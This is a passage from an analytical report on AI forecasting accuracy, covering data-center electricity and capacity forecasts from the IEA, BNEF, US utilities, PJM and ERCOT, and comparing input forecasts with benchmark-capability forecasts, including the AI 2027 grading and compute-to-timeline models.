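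A chip-based model can't tell a utility which substation to enlarge. Utilities start from their customers instead. Until a few years ago they mostly extrapolated from the number of customers and the growth of the economy. Now most of the expected growth comes from a list of very large projects, which a careful forecaster handles in steps:

1. Record the size and start date of each request.
2. Multiply by the probability that the developer will build the project.
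3. Multiply by the share of the requested power that the site will really use.
4. Allow for delays and for the months it takes to fill the building with servers.

If a utility gives a 1,000-megawatt request a 50% chance of going ahead and expects the site to use half of what it asked for, the request adds 250 megawatts to the forecast. A utility that applies neither discount adds the full 1,000 megawatts. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) points out that there is little historical data on facilities of this kind, which makes the percentages hard to choose.

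Forecasts based on chip shipments have been both lower and higher than those based on utilities' forecasts or individual projects. In mid-2024, the investment bank TD Cowen used chip shipments to project that US data centers would need 65 GW of additional power by 2030, while utilities' forecasts in 2025 added up to about 90 GW. But when BNEF tried both approaches in July 2026, its forecast from individual projects was 118 GW of data-center demand in 2030, and its forecast from chip deliveries was 42 GW higher.

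### Forecasts of electricity use and capacity

In January 2024 the IEA forecast that data centers, cryptocurrencies and AI would together use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026. Its base case was just over 800 TWh, up from 460 in 2022, according to the extract in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024).

The IEA's recent estimates leave out cryptocurrencies, so they can't be compared directly with its original forecast. If electricity use grows 14% to 17% this year, these estimates imply about 560 TWh in 2026, well below the forecast's base case. But the IEA also later put 2022 use at only 240 to 340 TWh without cryptocurrencies and data networks, a figure that appears in *World Energy Outlook 2024*. That is 120 to 220 TWh below its original 2022 estimate of 460 TWh. Adding the same amount to 2026 gives 680 to 780 TWh, slightly below the base case. This adjustment assumes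 that cryptocurrency use hasn't changed, and part of the difference between the two 2022 figures may come from a revised estimate of data-center use.

The IEA's mid-2024 update suggested that data centers, excluding cryptocurrencies, could rise from 1–1.3% of the world's electricity consumption in 2022 to 1.5–3% in 2026 (Spencer Jones, 2024, *Data centres' energy demand is increasing finds IEA*). World consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025 and should grow 3.6% in 2026, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Against that projected total, data centers' share in 2026 is about 1.9%, inside the forecast range but below its midpoint.

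| Forecast | Forecast value | Outcome | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2026, with cryptocurrencies (IEA, January 2024) | 800 TWh | 680–780 TWh | 1.03–1.18 |
| Share of world electricity, 2026 (IEA, mid-2024) | 2.25% (midpoint) | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| US data centers, 2026 (IEA, January 2024) | 260 TWh | About 245 TWh | 1.06 |
| World, 2025 (IEA, April 2025) | 477 TWh | 485 TWh | 0.98 |
| US capacity, end of 2025 (BNEF) | 40.5 GW | 47 GW | 0.86 |
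| Texas capacity, end of 2025 (BNEF) | 7.4 GW | 8.9 GW | 0.83 |

The IEA forecast in the third row came close to the outcome, probably because a high starting figure offset slow forecast growth. The IEA expected US data centers to go from 200 TWh in 2022 to almost 260 TWh in 2026, as S&P Global reported at the time, which is growth of only 7% a year. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026) puts their use at about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023. That comes to roughly 180 TWh, so the starting figure of 200 TWh for 2022 was probably too high, unless it included cryptocurrency mining.

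The fourth row uses the base case of the IEA's first report on AI, which projected that data-center electricity use would grow about 15% a year from 415 TWh in 2024. Use grew 17% in the first year, so the forecast missed about 10% of the growth. That is a good result, but over a very short period. The outcome also comes from the IEA's own model, not from electricity meters, so a mistake in the model could affect both figures in the same way.

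BNEF's forecast for 2025 was too low in almost every US region, with the largest gap in Texas. Some of the shortfall may have come from miscounting existing sites, since BNEF had published its previous outlook as recently as December 2025. It has since raised its project-based forecasts by 52% for 2030 and 83% for 2035. A year ago its analysts considered a 1-GW project large, and now they track more than 70 of them.

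Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report can't be scored yet, because it runs to 2028. Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues write in *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast* that the report projected growth in US data-center electricity use of 13% to 27% a year. A rough estimate of growth in 2025 is 20%, in the middle of that range. Total US electricity use has been growing by about 73 TWh a year, and data centers accounted for half of the growth in 2025, or about 36 TWh on a base of 180 TWh. The projected range is wide, since over five years 13% annual growth multiplies electricity use by 1.8 and 27% annual growth multiplies it by 3.3.

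The IEA's current forecast for 2030 may turn out too low. In April 2026 it kept its base case at about 950 TWh, and by November it expected roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025, but the April base case has it only tripling by 2030, or about 25% a year, and annual AI chip shipments growing just 2.2-fold in five years.

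The April forecast is also hard to reconcile with what companies are spending. It implies data-center investment of $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030. Five hyperscalers alone are on course to spend about $1.9 trillion in the first two of those years, if analysts are right about 2027. That would leave an average of about $670 billion a year for the other three, less than the same five companies are spending in 2026. (Capex and data-center investment don't cover exactly the same things.)

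The IEA is cautious because the supply chain can't keep up. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. Analysts think production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Despite such limits, spending forecasts have so far been too low.

### Utilities' forecasts and measured growth

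The consulting firm Grid Strategies adds up the peak-load forecasts that US utilities and grid operators file with the federal energy regulator. The combined growth forecast for the next five years rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025 (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025, *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*). The last increase was less sudden than it looks, because updates published after the 2024 filings had already raised that year's total to 127 GW.

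About 90 GW of the 166 GW comes from data centers, 30 GW from factories and the rest from oil and gas, electric vehicles, heating and other uses. Wilson and colleagues think the data-center part is about 25 GW too high, because outside analysts expected no more than about 65 GW. Some of those outside forecasts are now old, but 90 GW still looks high even after a year of upward revisions. BNEF's two forecasts of July 2026 imply that US data-center capacity will grow by 71 GW or 113 GW by 2030. If peak load stays at about 60% of capacity, it would rise by roughly 45 to 70 GW.

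Utilities do not always overestimate demand, however. The earlier forecasts, made before the surge in requests from data centers, were too low. In 2022 planners expected the national peak to rise from 804 GW to 822 GW by 2025. By 2025 they put that year's peak at 829 GW, so they had missed 28% of the growth. Texas has already passed the 85.2 GW that its planners forecast in 2022 for 2030.

Total electricity use has grown much more slowly than the new forecasts imply:

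| Period | Growth in US electricity use per year |
|---|---|
| 1960s | 7.4% |
| 2005–2019 | 0.1% |
| 2020–2025 | 1.7% |
| 2026 and 2027 (official forecast, September 2026) | 2% |
| 2025–2030 (sum of utility forecasts) | 5.7% |

The measured rates since 2005 come from *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026), by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). In February 2026 the EIA expected electricity use to grow 2.5% in 2027, but by September it expected about 2%, according to Walton's *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (2026). If the EIA is right about 2026 and 2027, electricity use would have to grow about 8% a year from 2028 to 2030 to match the utilities' total, which is faster than it grew in the 1960s, when Americans were installing air conditioning.

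Part of the gap comes from how some utilities convert peak load into energy. Their combined forecasts imply a load factor of 96% for new demand, so some planners seem to assume that new sites will run near peak load all year. Actual load factors at data centers are about 80%.

Even 2% growth in electricity use is a big change for the United States. Data centers accounted for half of US growth in 2025, according to *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use*, a news report on the IEA's annual review. Worldwide, data centers added 70 TWh, about 8% of the growth. The IEA had underestimated the change in the US. In January 2024 it expected total US electricity use to grow 1% a year in 2025 and 2026. A year later it doubled that rate, which added about 100 TWh to the forecast for 2026, and gave data centers as one major reason in *Entering the Age of Electricity*.

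### PJM and Texas

PJM runs the largest US grid, which covers all or part of 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest. In January 2026 it cut its forecast of the summer 2027 peak from about 164 GW to 160 GW because some projects it had counted lacked firm contracts or construction commitments. Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026) presents the cut as a reality check on AI, but that is only partly fair. For summer 2026, large loads such as data centers accounted for 0.7 percentage points of a 1.3% cut, according to the American Public Power Association. A weaker economic forecast and fewer expected electric vehicles explain the rest.

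Wilson and colleagues expected PJM to raise its 2030 forecast further, by as much as 27 GW. A few months later, PJM instead lowered its forecast for every year through 2032, though it still expected peak demand to grow 17% by 2030.

Small changes like this one matter because PJM uses its forecast to decide how much future generating capacity to buy. Its last auction cost $16.4 billion and still left it 6 GW short of the required reserves. Lowering the forecast by 4 GW removes most of that shortfall.

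By December 2024, customers had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to connect 63 GW of large loads, about three-quarters of it for data centers. Total requests rose to 130 GW by April 2025 and over 230 GW by January 2026. In an April 2026 filing, ERCOT projected that total demand would reach 367 GW by 2032, more than four times its record of 85.5 GW, but expressed doubt about that figure. Demand would have to grow about 27% a year to reach it. In February, the EIA had forecast that electricity use in the ERCOT region would grow about 10% a year through 2027, the fastest rate in the country.

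ERCOT's review of large projects due to start between 2022 and 2024 supports its doubts. The projects came online about 220 days late on average, and the data centers among them used only about half the power they had requested. ERCOT now produces an adjusted forecast that delays contracted projects by 180 days and halves their load. This forecast includes only 37% of the total requested for 2030. If new requests account for the whole increase in the April filing, the same discount would reduce the 2032 figure to about 190 GW, still more than twice the record.

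### How requests inflate a forecast

A developer who wants to build one data center may apply to several utilities and then choose whichever can connect it first. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls this "queue shopping". Each utility sees only the application it receives, and developers generally don't disclose the others.

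If a developer applies for 500 megawatts in four places and each utility gives the project a 50% chance, their forecasts add up to 1,000 megawatts for a data center that will use at most 500. The combined forecast is at least twice too high even though no utility's assumption is absurd. To get the total right, each utility would have to give the project a chance of 25% or less, but it can't know that without seeing the other applications. Pennsylvania recently passed a law that lets its regulator see customers' contracts and compare projects with PJM and other states, partly to catch these duplicates.

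Developers had requested 30 GW from the utility AEP Ohio, nearly three times its usual peak, before the state approved new terms for data centers in 2025. The terms included nonrefundable study fees, proof of financing and a penalty for leaving early. The queue then fell to 13 GW, and developers eventually signed contracts for 5.6 GW, or 19% of the original requests. Not all of the requests that disappeared were duplicates. Some developers may have had no financing, and others may have had real plans that the new terms made too expensive.

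Georgia will provide a similar test. As of May 2026, Georgia Power's list of possible large loads for 2032 totaled more than 68 GW, about four times the highest load in the company's history. More than 60 GW of that was in early review, with no binding commitment. Before 2021 the company connected about 0.1 GW of such customers a year, and connecting everything on the list by 2032 would require more than 11 GW a year.

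Delays are a separate source of error because they affect projects that developers do intend to finish. In May 2026 the bank JP Morgan found that construction hadn't started on more than 60% of the data-center capacity planned for 2027. RMI also cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the projects due by 2026 might not be running by the end of the year. Equipment shortages and local opposition both contribute to the delays. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition helped block or delay 20 US projects worth $98 billion.

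Delays affect the total less than these figures suggest. BNEF's project-based forecast has US data-center capacity growing about 20% a year. At that rate, a 220-day delay to every project would make a forecast of the total about 12% too high, while a developer that uses only half the power it requested makes the forecast for its site double the actual demand. Delays matter most over the next year or two, when much of the expected growth depends on a few unfinished sites, and a site that opens seven months late makes little difference to the total by 2030.

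### Earlier overforecasts

Utilities have a history of overestimating demand. The ten-year forecasts that Georgia Power filed annually with the federal regulator from 2007 to 2016 were consistently above the peak demand that followed. From 2017 its forecasts were much closer, until the 2023 forecast turned sharply upward. Manickaraj and colleagues point to the company's incentives. A regulated utility recovers the cost of new power plants from its customers, so customers carry most of the risk if a plant proves unnecessary.

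Incentives alone don't explain the record, because they presumably hadn't changed when the forecasts improved in 2017. The study's other argument, based on 100,000 simulations of data-center growth in the Southeast, is weaker. The utilities' forecasts were above the vast majority of the results, but each simulation drew its growth rate from 15 published forecasts for the US or the world. Only one of those rates is higher than the utilities' own, about 25% a year, which would triple the region's data-center capacity between 2025 and 2030. The result was therefore close to inevitable. It shows that the utilities expect the Southeast to grow faster than the country as a whole. They could be right, since developers are looking for new locations where power is easier to get.

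The best-known case is from Washington State. Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7% a year for 20 years, doubling every decade, and forecasts in the late 1960s and early 1970s assumed this would continue. The state's public power agency began building five nuclear plants to avoid a shortage. The energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke the trend, and demand fell far short of the forecasts. The agency completed only one plant, and in July 1983 it announced that it couldn't repay $2.25 billion of bonds. Some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished plants.

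Forecasters in Washington went wrong by extending a long, steady trend, whereas today's forecasters predict a sharp break from a flat one, based on the stated plans of customers who may never use the power. The people who pay face a similar risk, because power plants and transmission lines take much longer to build than data centers. Meta could cancel data centers within months in 2022 and 2023, but a utility that has started a gas plant needs about four years to finish it, and the average overhead transmission line takes more than ten.

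### Koomey's case for caution

Jonathan Koomey has studied the electricity use of computers for decades and is the best-known skeptic of large forecasts. His guide for regulators, written with the energy group Gridlab, makes several arguments:

- Analysts have repeatedly overestimated how much electricity information technology would use.
- Nobody knows how much computing people will want or how efficiently future chips will supply it.
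- Duplicate or inflated connection requests may be making forecasts too high.
- Data centers started from a small base, about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

Koomey is probably right about connection requests, and experience in Texas and Ohio supports him. His argument from history is less convincing for the present boom. By his own figures, data centers' share of US electricity rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023, which means their consumption grew about 30% a year. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold every year, yet data centers' total consumption still rose 17% in 2025. These efficiency gains led people to use AI more, and newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

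The other reply to Koomey is that some recent forecasts were too low. BNEF, which counts only projects it considers likely, underestimated US capacity in 2025, and the IEA underestimated growth in total US electricity use. A regulator who followed Koomey's advice would question the utilities' 90 GW, but shouldn't assume that the most cautious forecast is the most accurate.

### Why load forecasts run high while spending forecasts run low

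Investors' forecasts of data-center spending have been too low, while utilities' forecasts of data-center load look too high, even though both cover the same buildings. This is partly because analysts expected spending growth to return to normal, whereas utilities add up the power developers say they want.

Duplicate requests inflate utilities' queues but not hyperscalers' capex. A developer can ask four utilities to supply the same data center, but it pays for the building and the chips only once. Joining a queue also cost very little until recently, while a company that announces higher spending may see its share price fall.

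Delays also postpone load more than spending, because a company may pay for land, buildings and equipment a year or more before the site draws much power. If a transformer arrives seven months late, most of the spending still appears in this year's accounts, but the load moves to next year. Shortages can even raise spending while lowering load. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, which made each server more expensive and limited how many servers companies could build.

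## Whether input forecasts beat capability forecasts

The evidence is mixed on whether inputs such as compute, money and electricity are easier to forecast than AI's capabilities. Many people expect them to be, since data centers take years to build while a new training method can change test scores within weeks. But input forecasts have been both too high and too low, in the worst case by a factor of 55,000. The superforecasters of 2022 underestimated both inputs and capabilities, and in 2025 respondents to an online survey predicted several test scores more accurately than Wall Street predicted capex. The best evidence that inputs are easier to forecast comes from *AI 2027*, which forecast most inputs more accurately than capabilities.

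### Why the comparison is hard

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and a model's score is usually the percentage it solves. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 80% can't be more than 20 points too low. Capex and training compute have no such limit, so forecasts of them can be too low by any amount.

The horizons differ too. Most of the benchmark forecasts with known outcomes covered only a year or two. Cotra's forecast of the largest training run covered five years, so any error in the growth rate had longer to compound. The forecasters are also mostly different people. The analysts who follow Meta's capex don't publish forecasts of mathematics scores, so a difference in accuracy may come from the forecasters rather than the subject.

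Benchmark forecasts are easier to check, because developers publish their scores but keep their training compute secret.

### Forecasters who predicted both

The fairest test uses people who forecast both inputs and capabilities, as in the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analyzed. The tournament's crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much on compute. This difference in direction was statistically significant, but it doesn't show which kind of question was harder. The biggest surprises among the 69 resolved questions included compute questions as well as text and image benchmarks. The crowd wasn't very good overall. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's resolved numerical questions. A score of zero is no better than spreading probability evenly over the relevant range.

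The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better test, because it asked directly about the cost of the largest training run. It also had three benchmark questions. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened:

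| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median spending forecast for 2024 was $35 million, and their 95th percentile was $70 million. If the outcome was GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million, they had given roughly a 40% chance to a cost at least that high (interpolating between the two percentiles). If it was Gemini Ultra's rental cost of $190 million, they had given it less than a 5% chance, and it was a bigger surprise than any of the three benchmark scores. The spending forecast was therefore either the best of these forecasts or one of the worst, depending on the accounting method.

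The forecasts for 2030 were more clearly too low. Experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run that year to cost between $100 million and $180 million, according to Cotra, writing in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She correctly wrote at the time that both groups seemed to be "massively underestimating" future spending. At rental prices, Gemini Ultra had passed the upper figure by December 2023, 14 months after the tournament closed. Grok 4 cost more than twice that figure in 2025.

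The experts' forecasts were higher than the superforecasters' on spending and on all four measures of capability. This suggests that spending and capability forecasts both partly reflect a general view of how fast AI is moving, so someone who misjudges that pace will tend to get both wrong.

### Steinhardt's contest

*Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2021) describes an earlier contest that also covered both inputs and capabilities. The research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to answer six questions, four on benchmarks and two on compute.

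The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from about 7% in 2021 to 12.7% in June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Their errors on the other two benchmarks were small, and progress on one of them, a test of resistance to deliberately altered images, was slower than they expected.

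The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that a single Google model, Minerva, raised the record from 7% to 50%. Google published the result on June 30, 2022, the last day that counted for the forecast. If it had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Even then, the forecasters would have underestimated how soon models would reach about 50%, since they hadn't expected a score above that until 2025.

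The forecasters didn't foresee the compute outcomes well either. One question compared the largest Chinese and American training runs. They expected China's to be larger by 2025, but the largest known runs that year were all American. The other question was about the largest run outside China by any organization except OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft. By mid-2025 that was Grok 3, then the largest known run overall, trained by xAI, a company founded after the contest began.

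In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. Metaculus users did about as well. Forecasters on Hypermind, the platform he had used for the contest, did better than both Steinhardt and Metaculus users on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside their range for the second year in a row.

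Steinhardt also ranked the two groups from the 2022 tournament, placing both between Metaculus and Hypermind, with the AI experts above the superforecasters. This part of the ranking was provisional. The tournament had no question for 2023, so he compared its 2024 forecasts with newer Metaculus forecasts instead of an outcome. He had better evidence against the superforecasters' first answers, which gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed 55%. They had failed to predict Minerva, which came close to that score in 2022.

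Benchmark scores also depend on which tools the rules allow, much as spending totals depend on accounting. Soon after Steinhardt's second deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH when it could run code. The original forecasting question excluded calculators because a simple program can solve some problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Benchmark forecasts were better in 2025. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress over that year, and Epoch AI analyzed the results. The respondents weren't typical experts. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Some had strong records, though, and Cotra came third.

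The survey covered five benchmarks related to AI research:

- RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems
- SWE-bench Verified, real software problems from GitHub
- Cybench, tasks from professional hacking competitions
- OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer
- FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics problems

The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench (a forecast of 1.1 against a result of 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts) and on FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%). It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some respondents had expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores because such scores might attract scrutiny.

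The FrontierMath result was partly luck. OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24% while people were still submitting forecasts. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% too low, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% too high.

Respondents did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, an error factor of 0.53. On a log scale, the forecast missed 34% of the growth from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion. Revenue is an outcome of AI because it depends on what customers will pay for the models' work, even though companies then spend it on inputs.

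That starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch estimates that the total was $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Applying the respondents' expected 3.4-fold growth to the newer figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly half of the error (measured in logarithms). The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

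The respondents' 80% intervals also contained the true value more often for benchmark scores (70% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark) than for revenue (58%). They gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

### Scores on a scale without a ceiling

Comparing these errors with errors in compute or capex requires a scale that doesn't stop at 100%. One option is to convert each score to odds:

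odds = score ÷ (100% − score)

A score of 50% has odds of 1, 80% has odds of 4, and 90% has odds of 9. Dividing the forecast's odds by the outcome's gives an error factor that can grow without limit, like the one for capex. The share of growth missed then uses the logarithm of the odds instead of the percentage points:

- in points: (outcome − forecast) ÷ (outcome − start)
- in log-odds: log(outcome odds ÷ forecast odds) ÷ log(outcome odds ÷ starting odds)

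The table shows both versions for seven benchmark forecasts and also includes two input forecasts made about a year ahead. RE-Bench scores aren't percentages, so its ceiling is 1.82, the average of the highest possible scores on its tasks.

| Forecast | Start | Forecast value | Outcome | Error factor, scores | Error factor, odds | Share missed, points | Share missed, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
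| MATH, 2022 | 7% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 87% | 75% |
| MMLU, 2022 | 44% | 57% | 68% | 0.84 | 0.62 | 46% | 47% |
| RE-Bench, 2025 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6% | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.09 | 1.73 | −77% | −107% |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.76 | 0.36 | 43% | 48% |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 26% | 27% |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 4% | 4% |

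| Input forecast | Start | Forecast value | Outcome | Error factor | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run by January 2022 (Metaculus), petaflop/s-days | 3,640 | 16,229 | 13,542 | 1.2 | −14% |
| Capex of five companies, 2025 (analysts) | $241 billion | $289 billion | $416 billion | 0.70 | 67% |

With plain scores, the analysts' error factor of 0.70 is worse than the factor for every benchmark except MATH. With scores converted to odds, it is better than the factors for five of the seven benchmarks. The SWE-bench Verified forecast of 88% was only 9% higher than the actual score of 81%, but as odds it was too high by a factor of 1.73, because going from 81% to 88% means solving more than a third of the remaining problems.

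Ranking the forecasts by the share of growth they missed gives a different order. By that measure, the analysts did worse than five of the seven benchmark forecasts, whether benchmark scores are measured in points or in log-odds. Switching from points to log-odds changes only the order of the benchmark forecasts. SWE-bench Verified replaces MATH as the worst, and Cybench falls slightly behind MMLU.

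The starting value can matter even more than the scale. Some respondents saw an older record of 55% for SWE-bench Verified. Measured from 55%, the share missed is −27% in points and −44% in log-odds, far smaller than the figures in the table.

Neither input forecasts nor capability forecasts were better in both periods. The Metaculus forecast of the largest training run was clearly better than the forecasts for MATH and MMLU made around the same time. But measured by share of growth, the 2025 survey's forecasts for four of its five benchmarks were better than the analysts' forecasts.

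### The graded predictions of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* predicted both inputs and capabilities. The project graded its predictions in early 2026 by estimating a "pace of progress" for each quantity, where 100% means that progress matched the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, which the project summarized as about 65%.

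Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about compute, so the higher averages suggest that the compute predictions did better than the others. Two compute forecasts support this. Dean's forecast of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 missed about 13% of the year's growth, and the forecast of the leading company's compute costs was exact.

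The capability grades varied more. In the scenario, the SWE-bench Verified score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score the graders counted was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, so the gain was 19% of the expected one. But *Checking in on AI-2027* gives the same model 80%, which would make the gain 62% of the expected one. The higher score probably comes from letting the model make several attempts at each problem.

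The length of coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, as measured by the research organization METR, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory that the project originally published, which contained an error.

Coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programming) scored worst, at 17%. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed this mostly to a revised estimate of the level of uplift, not of how fast it was growing. They had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. By the end of the year, uplift was at about the level they had originally assumed for early 2025. In the comments on the grading post, the AI Futures Project called the grade arguably too harsh.

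OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario projected for a leading company.

In these results, input forecasts did better than capability forecasts, except for the largest training run, which the scenario overestimated by a factor of up to eight. Most of the predictions were also made less than a year ahead.

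### Whether inputs have an advantage

Construction times are the best reason to expect inputs to be more predictable than capabilities. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so a careful observer in 2024 could already see some of what companies would have in 2026. This probably helped Aschenbrenner, whose forecast of the largest site was nearly exact. However, construction only sets a limit on what a company can do with its chips, and the company may do less. Colossus 2 was big enough for a training run several times as large as GPT-6 Astra's, but no such run is known.

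Announced plans help forecast inputs over shorter periods, and Meta's guidance for 2025 was much closer to its actual spending than the analysts' forecasts were. But companies don't announce the compute for their next model, and their capex guidance covers only a year. Capability forecasters have no such guidance, although someone who worked with OpenAI's unreleased models could know a result in advance. One participant in the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did.

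Some inputs also followed smooth trends, though these didn't always last. Epoch's projection of training compute was close for Grok 4 but much too high for GPT-6 Astra only 14 months later.

Capability trends can look just as smooth when averaged over many benchmarks. Epoch AI combines benchmarks in an index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. The highest score among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year.

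A forecaster in mid-2024 who extrapolated from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the earlier rate of six points a year would have predicted a score of 142 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162. That forecast would have missed 64% of the rise. Analysts missed almost the same share of the rise in capex in 2025. Both trends were smooth before and after their slopes changed, but extrapolation failed across the change.

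Inputs also depend on capabilities, because companies spend more when they expect better models. Cotra's spending forecast assumed that promising research results would persuade companies to pay for larger runs. A forecaster who expects AI to improve slowly has little reason to predict a billion-dollar training run, even if they understand data-center construction well.

### From compute to timelines

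In his review of Cotra's report, Scott Alexander writes that her forecasts of money and chips were good, but that her forecast of when AI would reach a given level of ability was too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress. Forecasters can get the inputs right and still misjudge how capable a given amount of compute will make AI.

Epoch's index shows how loosely capability is tied to training compute. GPT-5 used about a quarter of GPT-4.5's training compute but scored 12 points higher. Grok 4 used ten times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored three points lower. A perfect forecast of the largest training run in 2025 would have been a poor guide to which model was best. The AI Futures Project gave compute less weight in its grading for a similar reason, writing that most of its uncertainty about timelines comes from how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

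But input forecasts can still move a timeline by decades. Hadshar put the 2022 superforecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model and left the rest unchanged. The probability that the compute needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The biggest cause was the superforecasters' forecast that spending would grow very slowly, so bad input forecasts would have produced a much later timeline.

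The superforecasters' own timelines were later still. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly. The odds differ by a factor of 14, whereas changing the model's inputs changed the odds by a factor of 3.4. Much of the larger gap comes from the definition of transformative AI, which required the world economy to grow more than 15% in a year. When asked instead about AI that could cheaply replace human workers, they gave 13% by 2070, which narrows the gap to a factor of 3.6. Under this second definition, rejecting the model's other assumptions mattered about as much as disagreeing about inputs.

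*AI 2027* seems to have made the opposite mistake to Cotra's. It was about right on the stock of chips and the leading company's budget, but capabilities advanced at about two-thirds of the pace it predicted. It may have overestimated how much additional compute would improve capabilities, or the error may have been in the inputs, because the largest training runs were much smaller than predicted. One year of data isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

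The project has since tried to estimate the link directly. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) anchors the forecast on coding uplift, revenue or METR's task lengths, each as a function of effective compute. It gives uplift the most weight, partly because uplift minus one appears to grow roughly exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute. That is the same as a power law:

uplift − 1 ≈ a × (effective compute)^k

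This ties the forecast to something observable, but it is partly circular because effective compute includes algorithmic progress, which researchers estimate from model performance.

Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two has so far been little help in choosing between timelines for human-level machines. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmark scores measure progress towards machines that can do every job.
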